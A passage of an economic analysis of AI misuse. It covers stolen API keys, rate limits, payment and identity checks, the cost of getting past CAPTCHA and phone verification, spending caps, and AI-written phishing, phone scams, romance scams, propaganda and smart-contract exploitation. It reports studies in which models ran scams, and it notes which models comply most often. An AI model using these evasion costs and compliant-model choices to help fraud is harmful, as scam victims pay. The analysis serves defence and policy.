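The first reading fits the thieves better than their customers. Someone who has just stolen an uncapped key can run almost anything on it for as long as it lasts. But any tokens the thief uses could have been sold to a reseller's customers instead. A short personal email costs 1.6 cents on Claude Fable 5.2, so a thief who could sell those tokens at half price gives up 0.8 cents by using them on the email. Storm's pharmacy spam earned about a thousandth of that per message. A thief with willing buyers would therefore sell the tokens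 rather than use them for spam, even though the victim pays either way. The argument fails if the key can supply more tokens than buyers want, because using the surplus doesn't lose the thief any sales.

Buyers further down the resale chain get a discount, often of around half, on a product that may not be genuine and may soon disappear. The discount matters to attackers with thin margins, but it makes little difference to a company fraudster who can afford the official price or a spammer who can rent a small open-weight model for a few cents per million tokens.

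Stolen access makes the most difference to attackers who need billions of tokens from one of the best models and couldn't pay for them. This describes people running hacking agents much better than people writing scam emails. The traffic that Wiz recorded is consistent with this, though Wiz doesn't say what the requests were for. Three quarters of the successful requests went to Anthropic's expensive Opus models, even though cheap ones were available on the same account. The thieves first requested Claude Fable 5.1, a better model, but the stolen keys didn't give access to it, so they used Opus 5.5 instead.

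## Rate limits, payment checks and identity checks

Besides charging for use, providers limit how much each account can use, ask for a bank card, and sometimes check the customer's identity. These obstacles to attackers affect different parts of the profit formula. A rate limit restricts how many targets an attacker can reach from one account in a day. A payment requirement makes each account cost more and leaves a record that investigators can follow. An identity check raises the chance of punishment and lets a provider ban a person instead of just an account.

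### What one free account allows

Groq runs open-weight models for customers. Its *Rate Limits* lists quotas of 30 requests a minute, 1,000 requests a day and 200,000 tokens a day for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Groq describes these as the base limits of its Developer plan, but Fishbein found similar request limits on the free plan in June 2026.

The short personal email priced earlier takes 800 tokens, so an account with these limits can write 250 a day. At the prices LLM Stats lists for this model on Groq, they would cost about 6.4 cents. The agent's run of 1,000 steps needs 12.6 million tokens, which would take 63 days under the same daily limit. Each step also uses 12,600 tokens, more than Groq's limit of 8,000 tokens a minute, so the agent couldn't run on this account without changes.

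OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models, limits free use by the number of requests instead of tokens. A new user gets 50 requests a day, and anyone who has ever bought $10 of credits gets 1,000, even after spending the credits. The 1,000-step run would take 20 days on a new account, or one day after a $10 purchase. That day's use would be worth $2.16 at DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's price per token. In practice users may get less, because providers slow down free requests at busy times and failed attempts count toward the quota.

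Some free plans are becoming stricter. In June, Fishbein listed Cerebras, another hosting company, as giving away about a million tokens a day on several models without asking for a card. According to Cerebras' *Rate limits*, new customers now get $5 of credit once they add a verified payment method, and the credit expires after 30 days. At Groq's prices for gpt-oss-120b, the old allowance was worth between $4.50 and $18 a month, so the new credit may be worth about as much as one month of the old plan. But the credit doesn't renew, and someone who wants more free credit has to get another card verified.

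### The price of another account

Groq applies its limits to a whole organisation, so someone who wants more free tokens needs more accounts, because extra API keys share the same limit. Fishbein thinks attackers can replace an account when it reaches its limit. OpenRouter says extra accounts won't help its users because it manages capacity globally. A provider's ability to enforce a limit per customer depends on whether it can recognise the same customer under several names, which depends on what it asks for at sign-up.

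One common sign-up check is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle (usually distorted text) that people can solve more easily than software. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, tested eight services that sent these puzzles to human workers, mostly in poorer countries, and charged between $1 and $20 per thousand. Some workers earned as little as 50 cents per thousand, down from about $10 in 2007. At the lowest retail price, a solved puzzle cost a tenth of a cent, which a free account worth 6.4 cents a day earns back in less than half an hour. Solving the puzzles may be even cheaper now that AI models can read distorted text.

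Motoyama and colleagues argue that a CAPTCHA should be judged by how much it costs the attacker, since anyone willing to pay can get past it. Pharmacy spam earned about a thousandth of a cent per message, so a webmail account that cost a tenth of a cent to open broke even after about 100 messages. If the email provider closed the account before then, the spammer lost money. The provider could therefore rely on the cheap puzzle at first and save more expensive checks for accounts approaching the break-even point.

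In 2010, Google responded to signs of bulk sign-ups, such as several new accounts from one internet address, by asking for a phone number and texting it a code. Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts, which had sold for $8 per thousand on underground markets, became hard to find at any price. They suspected that criminals would get around the phone check too.

Sellers now run "farms" of thousands of SIM cards to receive the verification codes for people who want fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports their prices over the year to July 2025. The last column of the table shows how long a free account worth 6.4 cents a day would have to last to cover the cost of one phone check.

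| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification | Days to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | about 1 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | about 2 |
| United States | $0.26 | about 4 |
| Australia | $3.24 | about 51 |
| Japan | $4.93 | about 77 |

These prices are averages across many platforms. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* explains that a script collects prices from several large sellers and gives more weight to phone numbers in plentiful supply. It lists OpenAI among the platforms for which sellers offer verifications, but the averages don't show what an OpenAI account costs. The Russian price is out of date because a new Russian law led sellers to suspend Russian numbers in September 2025.

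Some purchased verifications also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90% with another. If buyers also have to pay for failed attempts, a verification priced at 26 cents costs about $1.24 per success from the first seller and 29 cents from the second.

A spammer who wants to write a million emails in one day on a free tier like Groq's would need 4,000 accounts. If each account needs an American phone number, the numbers cost $1,040, while paying for the day's tokens would cost $255. The free accounts are cheaper only if most of them survive for more than four days. A rate limit makes an account take longer to repay its cost, so it works best when the provider also closes abusive accounts quickly.

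A generous quota can undo this. The billion free tokens a month in Fishbein's example, worth about $40, come from Mistral, a French AI company that requires a verified phone number. An account with a British number would pay for itself in about two hours, and one with a Japanese number in less than four days.

Attackers can also choose where their phone numbers come from. In Japan and Australia, SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, which is probably why fake accounts there cost so much, though the average prices can't separate the two causes. A platform that accepts numbers from everywhere gets little protection from Japan's rules, because the attacker will buy a British or American number instead. The Cambridge researchers found evidence of this in elections. In the month before a national vote, account prices in that country rose by 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram,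 which both show the phone number to other users. Prices did not rise in the same way for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can pass as local in another.

Sellers can also use one SIM card to verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. They recover the card's cost from the popular platforms and can then sell verifications for the rest at little extra expense to themselves. Passing an AI company's phone check therefore costs an attacker much less than a new SIM card would.

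*Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), says that whether a fee of $0.002 per access would deter enough abuse is an empirical question. Judging by these prices, such a fee would stop hardly anyone who wants model tokens, but a fee of a few dollars would stop most people from collecting small free quotas.

### Requests that fit within any quota

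Rate limits do very little to prevent harms that need only a few requests. OpenRouter's smallest free allowance, 50 requests a day, is enough for a scammer to draft and polish one message to a company's accounts department, for a stalker to ask how to find someone who has moved, or for a would-be poisoner to ask a handful of questions. No provider could set the limit low enough to stop these people without making the service useless to everyone else.

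Limits stop attackers who need many requests and earn little from each one. They also slow down anyone running a large job from a single account, including a thief. In a case that CrowdStrike studied, a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes and slowed down only because of a rate limit. If an attacker needs only a few answers, the provider has to rely on the model's refusals or on knowing who is asking.

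### Spending caps

A thief with a stolen API key doesn't have to pass a card or identity check, because the key's owner has already done so, but the owner's spending cap still applies. If the cap is $250 a month, the thief can use at most about $250 worth of tokens in a month, minus whatever the owner has already used.

A cap also makes a stolen key worth less to a buyer. In the invented market where 5% of $30 keys work, a working key costs $600 on average. If it stops working after $250 worth of tokens, the buyer has paid more than twice the list price for them.

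According to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, every billing account has a monthly spending cap by default, which rises automatically as the customer moves up through "usage tiers". Google may also limit spending over any ten-minute period, depending on the customer's billing history. The last column gives the shortest time in which a thief could use up the monthly cap if both limits apply.

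| Tier | Requirement | Monthly cap | Limit per ten minutes | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An active billing account | $250 | $10 | about 4 hours |
| 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first payment | $2,000 | $200 | about an hour and a half |
| 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 | $200 | 17 hours to several days |

The automatic upgrades weaken the protection for small customers. The Mexican company that lost $82,314 in two days normally spent about $180 a month. A customer who spends that much passes $1,000 within six months and moves to the top tier, where the cap is at least $20,000. A $20,000 cap would have cut the company's loss by about three quarters, but the remaining bill would still have equalled nine years of its normal spending.

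Customers can set their own lower spending caps on each Google project. A cap takes about ten minutes to stop usage once it is reached, and the customer pays for anything used in the meantime, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*. With a limit of $200 per ten minutes, the delay might cost a top-tier customer about $200 more, but a $500 cap would still keep the total far below the $20,000 cap that would otherwise apply.

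OpenAI sets a monthly usage limit for each customer. Customers can add lower hard limits for the whole organisation or for one project, as OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* explains, and can raise or remove them later. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes older documentation in which exceeding a project's budget triggered alerts but did not stop requests. The new limits do stop requests, but OpenAI's *Spend limits* warns that recorded spending can slightly exceed the limit before they take effect.

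Paying in advance also limits a thief to what is left in the balance. Google's *Prepay for the Gemini API to get more control over your spend* presents prepayment as a way to avoid surprise charges. Google also lets customers reload the account automatically when the balance runs low. With that setting on, a thief who runs down the balance triggers another payment, so the balance no longer caps what the thief can use.

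Spending caps and prepaid balances are hard to enforce precisely because a provider learns the cost of a request only when it finishes. OpenRouter points out that many requests running at once could commit a customer to more than their balance covers. This risk matters for theft because thieves send requests as fast as they can. For some of its smaller and newer prepaid accounts, OpenRouter estimates the cost of each request in advance and rejects any that the balance wouldn't cover.

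Some customers avoid low spending caps because a business that sells a service built on a model goes offline when it reaches its cap, perhaps on its busiest day. A thief can also use up the allowance on purpose, which leaves the victim with an outage instead of a huge bill. For a company with steady, modest use, a cap at two or three times its normal spending is still much safer than no cap. Caps don't stop attackers who pay their own bills, and they don't help when a key has none, as with the free credits that a thief took from METR.

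### Paying and getting paid

Payments have been a serious weak point for at least one kind of online crime, the sale of goods through spam. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected nearly a billion links from spam emails over three months in 2010, followed them to shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders. They traced the payments for 76 purchases to only 13 banks. When they weighted the shops by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods.

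A service that much of the spam depends on is a good target only if it is hard to replace. Nearly 40% of the web addresses in the spam also came from a single Russian registrar, but a spammer who lost an address could buy another for less than a dollar. Replacing a bank was much harder because few banks would knowingly take on such customers, and opening an account took days or weeks. Shops could instead use a middleman's account, but that took at least five days, and the middleman held back some of the money as security.

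Levchenko and colleagues measure the damage from losing a resource as the cost of replacing it plus the revenue lost in the meantime. The Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign took in about $7,000 a day, so it would have lost about $35,000 in revenue over five days without a bank. More hijacked computers wouldn't have helped, because every sale had to go through the same account. The shops also depended on Visa and Mastercard, the only two card networks that reached enough of their Western customers.

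Levchenko and colleagues did not close any accounts themselves, so their argument relies on how few banks there were and how slowly a shop could replace one. They kept placing orders for four months after the main study and found that many of the shops still used the same banks, but many others had switched, so changing banks was slow but possible.

Payment may be less of a weak point when criminals buy access to models, because a pharmacy has to accept money from thousands of strangers with ordinary bank cards, while a criminal who wants tokens only has to make one payment that goes through. Motoyama and colleagues showed how easily a buyer can avoid using a name. They paid CAPTCHA-solving services with prepaid Visa gift cards and used an anonymous mobile phone when a service wanted to call them. The gift cards came from a national bank, so a seller may learn little about a buyer even from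 a payment through a regulated bank.

Fishbein describes middlemen that accept cryptocurrency without checking anyone's identity, and then pay for a genuine account with an AI provider. If the provider detects abuse, it can close the account, but a replacement is cheap and the payment record leads only to the middleman.

Requiring a payment card stops people who want many free accounts that are each worth little. It slows down attackers who often lose accounts and need a new card each time. It may deter amateurs who would use their own card and fear that the police could trace it. It does not stop anyone who uses a stolen API key or gets access through a middleman.

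The lesson from the pharmacies applies better to resellers, who also have to collect money from many customers. A reseller that takes bank cards could lose its income if card networks or banks closed its account, however many stolen keys it had. This pressure would be weaker on resellers that take cryptocurrency, or that sell through Chinese marketplaces where Visa and Mastercard have little influence.

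### Checking who the customer is

An identity check can deter attackers whom prices and quotas don't, because its effect doesn't depend on how many tokens they use. The invented company fraud leaves a profit of $395 per target. Suppose the fraudster would lose $100,000 if caught. If the chance of being caught is one in 10,000 for each target, the expected punishment is only $10. If a verified name on the account raises that chance to one in 200, the expected punishment is $500, and the fraud loses money.

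Identity checks deter misuse through the threat of arrest only if the name is real and the police can reach the person. That threat does little against a fraudster in a country that doesn't cooperate with foreign police, or against a state's own hackers. Even then, banning a person can be more of a nuisance to an attacker than banning an account, because the attacker needs someone else's identity to return, rather than just a new email address.

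Checks also differ in what they verify. One of the CAPTCHA-solving services required a phone call before approving a new account. The caller asked Motoyama and colleagues only whether they had opened an account, and approved it even though the voice clearly didn't match the gender of the customer's name. Confirming a phone number by text message shows that someone has access to a SIM card. Before opening an account for a shop, a bank investigates the business itself, which is why the process takes so long.

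A record of normal use is also evidence about a customer. Google's highest tier requires $1,000 in payments and 30 days of history, and Google can refuse an upgrade if it finds other problems. The customer gets services for the $1,000, but a criminal who loses the account has to wait another month to qualify with a new one. This resembles the pharmacies' problem with banks. The wait also gives criminals a reason to steal or buy old accounts instead of opening new ones.

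The biggest gap in any identity check is that it covers the account holder, but someone else may be using the key. A thief with a verified company's key looks like that company to the provider. The thief is still limited to what the account has permission to do, which is why the thieves in the case Wiz followed couldn't use Claude Fable 5.1.

This suggests limiting the most dangerous abilities to the few accounts that need them. A provider could give ordinary customers a model that refuses to build working attacks on software, and give a less restricted version to security teams whose identity and work it has checked. Far fewer keys would then be worth stealing to build such attacks, and the provider could watch those keys more closely. The same arrangement could cover the parts of biology that would help someone make a weapon.

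### What identity checks cost everyone else

An identity check takes time from every customer to catch a few attackers, who are probably a small minority. If, hypothetically, one customer in 10,000 is an attacker and each check takes ten minutes, honest customers spend nearly 1,700 hours on checks for every attacker. Companies also have a reason to hesitate, because even simple CAPTCHAs can drive away a substantial number of customers, according to earlier research that Motoyama and colleagues cite.

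The loss of privacy is a more lasting problem. People ask models about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles. A provider that stores a copy of a user's passport with those conversations has records that a thief, a court or a government might want. Using a separate company to check identity reduces the risk, but it means trusting that company with the documents.

Researchers who study crime sometimes have good reasons to stay anonymous. Motoyama and colleagues, for example, avoided using a university phone number because it might have changed how the services treated them. Security researchers also ask for the same things as attackers, such as a working exploit for a flaw they have just found. When they apply for special access, those with an employer can cite it, but a student or an independent researcher may have only past work to show.

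Some honest people can't pass the check because they have no passport, have documents that the checking company doesn't accept, or live in a country that the provider doesn't serve. If the check were stricter, more of them would turn to unofficial resellers, as many researchers in places such as China already have because their access is restricted.

These drawbacks are hard to justify for ordinary uses, such as writing emails, because the check would burden millions of people and a scammer could switch to another model in minutes. They are much easier to justify for a small set of abilities that few people need and that could be used to cause great harm in a few requests.

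### Getting around all three with open-weight models

Rate limits, payment checks and identity checks don't apply to someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own hardware. This is a strong objection to relying on them, and for scam emails it is nearly decisive. A scammer loses almost nothing by switching to an open-weight model, so an AI company that required a passport from every customer would inconvenience its customers and hardly reduce the number of scam emails.

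The objection is weaker for work that needs the best models. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking-related skills. A check on the closed models can delay most attackers' access to a new level of hacking ability by about half a year. Whether that delay justifies the check depends on how defenders use it. If software companies use the closed models to find and fix their flaws first, attackers will have less to exploit when the open-weight models catch up.

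Some of these checks can still apply to open-weight models. Most people who want to run a large one have to rent a server, so the hosting company can ask for a card or an identity document even though the model's developer can't. People can get around these checks with gift cards, stolen accounts and middlemen, as they can with any AI provider. A company that rents out a bare server also has less information for spotting misuse, because it doesn't normally see what its customer asks the model to do.

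## Phishing, fraud and propaganda

Phishing, fraud and propaganda consist largely of writing to people, so a language model can take over much of the paid work. How much the price of running the model limits them depends on how much of the work people still do and what else the attacker has to buy.

### Phishing emails based on research

Spear phishing is phishing tailored to the recipient. Hazell (2023) made an early estimate of its cost in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*. He had OpenAI's models write individual emails to more than 600 British Members of Parliament, and calculated that a thousand such emails would cost $10 on Anthropic's best model of the time. The estimate covers only the cost of writing the emails.

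*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people fall for personalised phishing emails written by AI. The study recruited 101 people around universities, who gave their affiliation and field and expected targeted marketing emails. For each person in the automated group, a tool searched the web, compiled a profile and wrote an email. The control group received adapted spam, and 12% of them clicked on the link. The click rate was 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for the automated emails, and 56% when a person checked and corrected the tool's work. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind the 54% could be from 35% to 72%. The automated emails clearly did better than ordinary spam, but the study is too small to rank them against the experts' emails.

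The same article claims that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The claim comes from a model that can be written as

profit per email = click rate × conversion rate × payoff − wage × time − fixed costs

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that bring in money. Nobody in the study lost money, so Heiding and colleagues used rates from legitimate online marketing: 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%. They took the payoff, $136 per victim, from an industry estimate. The table uses the middle conversion rate and the global average wage of $2.25 an hour.

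| | Human expert | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected income per email | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Inference | none | $0.04 |
| Web domain to send from | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Phisher's time | 30 minutes ($1.13) | 1 minute ($0.04) |
| Profit per email | $0.60 | $1.63 |
| Profit per hour | $1.19 | $98 |

In this case, a phisher who automates earns about 82 times as much per hour as one who doesn't, and 36 times as much at the highest conversion rate. The advantage per email is less than threefold. The rest of the advantage comes from writing to 60 people an hour instead of two, which only helps a phisher who has that many suitable targets.

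The 30-minute figure is hard to defend. The experts wrote one email, an invitation to join a research project, and sent it to all 24 people in their group. Spreading the half hour over 24 recipients gives 75 seconds each, which would raise the experts' profit to about $80 an hour. Heiding and colleagues reasonably point out that one email wouldn't suit a larger and more varied group, but the huge multiples appear only if every recipient needs a separate email.

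Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. At the middle conversion rate, about one automated email in 79 leads to a payment. If collecting each payment took an hour, the automated phisher's profit would fall from $98 to about $55 an hour.

The click rate may be the weakest assumption. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and only 12 of the emails (4.5%) drew a click. The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, so they may have been unusually careful. At a 4.5% click rate, an email brings in 14 cents on average instead of $1.72.

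At the study's prices, inference made up nearly half of the nine-cent cost of each automated email, but the price of inference could have risen about 42-fold before the phisher lost money. At the older volunteers' click rate, it could have risen only 2.4-fold. A phisher with such low returns would probably stop researching each person and send everyone the same text, as Heiding and Lermen did with their templates. In that case, the price of inference determines how personal the emails are but has little effect on how many the phisher sends.

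Prices have since fallen. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs less than a twentieth as much per token as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the automated emails in the university study. If the DeepSeek model used as many tokens, the research and writing would cost about 0.2 cents per email, less than the cost of the domain.

Building the tool is a bigger expense. Heiding and colleagues value their 260 hours of development at $16,120. To recover that, a phisher would have to write to 2,832 people at the highest conversion rate, 9,878 at the middle one and 45,860 at the lowest. This development cost is the fixed cost F in the break-even condition, and it favours gangs that run large or repeated campaigns.

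Cheap inference helps defenders too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones, though 18 is far too few to show how often it would block legitimate mail. Screening an email with GPT-5 cost about a third of a cent at 2025 prices. But a defender has to screen every email, so if one in a hundred is phishing, the defender spends 34 cents for each phishing email that arrives, while the attacker spent nine cents on it.

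### Scams that need a conversation

Many frauds need a conversation, and fraudsters used to have to pay someone to hold it. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) studied a common scam on second-hand marketplaces, in which the seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee of $35 to $70 in advance, and never delivers. Ten current models played both the sellers and the buyers in 1,200 conversations. The buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations, usually by the seller's third message.

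Running both sides of the conversations cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment obtained. With the cheaper models, it cost less than half a cent per payment. The buyers were models instructed to want the furniture, so real people would surely pay less often. But even if only one conversation in a hundred succeeded, inference would cost about $1.50 per payment, or 4% of the smaller fee.

The models differed in how often they carried out the scam, and this matters more than their price. Grok refused every time. Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery, which defeats the scam. Kimi, an open-weight model, took the money in 99 of its 120 conversations. A scammer can choose the model that complies most often, so refusals by other models do little to raise the cost of the scam.

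Automated phone scams cost more than written ones because they require a synthetic voice. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that phones people and asks for confidential information. In a test on 240 volunteers who played employees of an invented company, 52% gave the information away. The 720 calls in the experiment cost about $422. The synthetic voice accounted for 68% of that, the phone service for 23%, and the language model for only 8%.

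A call that asked for confidential information cost about 39 cents. Success rates ranged from 77% among volunteers who received no warning to 33% among those who received the strongest warning, so each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16. The strongest warning more than doubled the cost of a success, while doubling the price of the language model would have raised it by about 8%.

These calls lasted 109 seconds on average. Paying a person for that time would cost about seven cents at the global average wage and about $1.05 at the average American wage. So in 2024 the software was cheaper than an American caller but several times more expensive than a caller in a poor country, not counting the time people spend between calls.

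Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, tested AI agents on the steps that come after a victim cooperates, such as logging in to an account and moving the money, with a researcher playing a credulous victim. The agents succeeded in 36% of attempts, at an average cost of under $0.75 per success, but that average leaves out the failed attempts. A bank transfer cost $2.51 and worked one time in five. If failures cost as much as successes, each completed transfer cost more than $12.

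### Romance scams and forced labour

In a romance-baiting scam, a scammer befriends or courts the victim online for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia run many of these scams from guarded compounds, often with trafficked workers. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, most of them survivors of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did nothing but find targets and talk to them.

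Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could do that work. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, without knowing that one was software. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The software persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so real scammers may be more persuasive. Installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

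Scam compounds still use people, despite how good the models are. Insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through an API. A rough calculation suggests that this depends on the model. If one worker sends 800 short replies in a twelve-hour day, and a model needs 5,000 tokens of input and 50 of output for each, the day's replies would cost about $34 on Claude Fable 5.2 and 62 cents on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Twelve hours of work at the global average wage cost $27. Trafficked workers may cost their captors less than that, even though they have to be housed, fed and guarded.

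At late-2026 prices, the insiders' claim holds only for expensive models used without caching. If nine tenths of the input came from the cache, the $34 cost would fall below $6. The syndicates' rules may have kept costs up. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, which ruled out some of the cheapest. Workers mostly pasted messages into ordinary ChatGPT accounts, which don't charge by the message. All 34 insiders interviewed since late 2024 used AI at work, but none described a scam that ran without people.

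Cheaper inference also lets scammers pursue less promising targets. Courting one target with 40 replies a day for 90 days would cost about $151 on Fable 5.2 without caching and $2.81 on DeepSeek's model. The $10,000 lost by one victim would cover the cost of courting 66 people on Fable 5.2 and more than 3,500 on DeepSeek's model. The compounds now quickly drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical because a worker's time is too valuable to spend on them, but with a cheap model they could keep trying.

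### Propaganda

Propagandists also pay people to write, but they don't collect money from each reader, so the useful comparison is between the cost of human and machine writing. Musser (2023) modelled it in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. The model has five main quantities:

- w, the hourly wage
- L, the number of posts a person writes in an hour
- α, how many times faster a person can prompt a model and review its output than write a post
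- IC, the inference cost of one output
- p, the share of outputs good enough to use

A human-written post costs w ÷ L. If a person reviews the model's output, each usable post costs

(w ÷ (α × L) + IC) ÷ p

The division by p is there because the propagandist also pays to generate and review the outputs that nobody uses.

Musser used reports on Russian operations to estimate that propagandists earn $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and write 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average of $0.44 per post. He had to guess how much faster a person can review a model's post than write one, and used a range of 2 to 10 times. Across thousands of random combinations of these values, he found that a model becomes worth using once about a quarter of its output is usable. A highly reliable model could cut the cost of writing by up to 70%.

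Inference is a small part of this cost, as an example with current prices shows. Suppose a writer earns $4 an hour and in that time can either write ten posts or review 50 generated ones. Suppose also that each generated post takes 200 input tokens and 40 output tokens, and that 75% of Fable 5.2's posts are usable, compared with 65% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's.

| Method | Labour per usable post | Inference per usable post | Total for ten million posts |
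|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | $0.40 | none | $4.0 million |
| Fable 5.2 with review | $0.107 | $0.004 | $1.11 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with review | $0.123 | less than $0.0001 | $1.23 million |

Fable 5.2 is the cheaper choice even though its tokens cost more than fifty times as much, because reviewers throw away fewer of its posts. Inference makes up only 4% of the cost. The $2.9 million saving is close to the $3 million Musser calculated for a campaign of the same size with a model that is 75% reliable.

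A propagandist who skipped the review could generate ten million posts for $32,000 on Fable 5.2, or $540 on DeepSeek's model. Musser thinks this could work when the aim is only to distract people and the quality of each post hardly matters.

### How much monitoring adds

A company that runs a closed model can watch for propaganda and close the accounts involved. Musser includes this in his cost model as an expected penalty per output, equal to the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of regaining access. In a summary for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he estimates that a 10% chance of detection per output could wipe out the $3 million saving if each detection led to about an hour of extra work. He thinks that detection rate would be extremely hard to achieve.

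In the example above, an hour of work costs $4. If Fable 5.2 were the only model available, its provider would have to catch about one output in 18 before human writers became cheaper. But the propagandist can run the open-weight model unmonitored on their own server, and switching to it becomes worthwhile once the provider catches about one output in 440. The cost per post then rises from 11.1 to 12.3 cents, and better monitoring can't raise it further.

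The same limit applies to price rises. If Fable 5.2 cost four times as much, the propagandist would switch to an open-weight model and again pay about 11% more than before. Monitoring or higher prices could therefore drive propagandists away from one company's model without greatly reducing propaganda. The limit would be higher if open-weight models were much worse at the job, which is unlikely for short posts. The penalty may also be smaller than Musser assumed, since a phone number for a new account often costs less than a dollar.

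### What attackers still have to pay for

Once AI makes the text almost free, sending phishing emails costs more than writing them. Heiding and colleagues allow a cent per email for domains, because spam filters block a domain after about a hundred messages and phishers must keep buying new ones. At that rate, the domains for a million emails would cost $10,000, while writing each recipient a short personal email would cost $255 in total on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Someone who sends through hijacked computers or stolen email accounts may avoid part of the domain cost.

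Accounts are a similar expense. Insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues described buying identity documents for $70 to $100 to set up a social media profile, and one had heard that a copy of a fake investment site cost a little over $200. Propagandists need far more accounts, but each one is cheaper. If each account posts ten times a day and lasts a week, a campaign of ten million posts needs about 143,000 accounts. Verifying each account with an American phone number, at 26 cents each, would cost about $37,000 in total, roughly seventy times the price of generating the text with DeepSeek's model.

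Musser's model covers only the cost of producing posts, but even ten million posts achieve nothing if nobody reads them, and buying accounts doesn't guarantee readers. Fraudsters also need to reach people. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) simulated fraud by groups of AI agents on a social platform. Success in private conversations was not enough for large-scale harm, because the agents also had to attract victims in public and get them to transfer money.

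In romance scams, skilled people still collect the money. Scam compounds hand each victim to senior staff for the final stage, because a mistake there would waste weeks of preparation. If the senior staff are already busy, automating the earlier conversations lets a syndicate employ fewer workers but not rob more victims. To grow, it would have to find more senior staff and launder more money, or trust a model with the final stage.

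### Have losses risen?

Losses to fraud are rising, but it is hard to tell how much of the increase is due to AI. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that phishing incidents rose by more than 200% between 2019 and 2023. ChatGPT was not released until November 2022, so language models could explain most of that rise only if most of it came in the final year. Heiding and Lermen report that Americans aged 60 and over lost nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, and that reports of costly impersonation scams in this age group had more than quadrupled since 2020, a trend that also started before ChatGPT.

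Hazell cites the security company Darktrace, which reported a 135% rise in novel social engineering attacks on its customers between January and February 2023 and attributed it to chatbots. But a one-month rise among one company's customers could have many causes, and the timing alone doesn't show that a model wrote the messages.

The FBI's 2025 report is its first with a section on AI. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. The average loss was more than $140,000 per complaint, far more than inference could plausibly have cost the criminals. A complaint that mentions AI may concern a faked video of a celebrity, a chatbot or a bogus AI investment, and victims can't report AI use they didn't notice.

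None of these figures shows that fraud would have been lower without AI. The interviews with compound insiders suggest a slower change, in which models help workers write and translate but people still run the scams. Nobody knows how many fraudulent approaches people receive, including the ones they ignore. If scammers sent ten times as many messages and each was a tenth as likely to succeed, the number of victims would stay the same.

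## Hacking: paying for many attempts

Fraudsters often spend more on domains, accounts and staff than on inference, but for someone using an AI agent to break into software, inference can be almost the whole cost. The agent takes many steps, most attempts fail, and the provider still bills for the failures. Other costs can be very low because software can often test whether an exploit works, so nobody has to read through the failed attempts.

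The clearest figures come from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and pay out cryptocurrency without anyone's approval. A flaw in one can let a thief take the money directly. In a 2025 project for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, using a simulated copy of the blockchain. The runs cost $3,476 and found two new flaws, which a thief could have exploited for $3,694. Inference would have used up 94% of the takings. A price rise of just over 6% would have wiped out the profit, whereas the automated phisher modelled by Heiding and colleagues could have absorbed a 42-fold rise.

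### Cost per success

An attacker has to pay for all the attempts it takes to get one that works:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Each GPT-5 run cost $1.22 on average and about one in 1,425 succeeded, so each vulnerable contract cost $1,738 to find. A 2024 estimate was much lower because the targets were easier. Fang, Kang and two colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent public descriptions of 15 known flaws. Each run cost $3.52 and 40% succeeded, so each exploit cost $8.80, compared with their estimate of $25 for a human expert.

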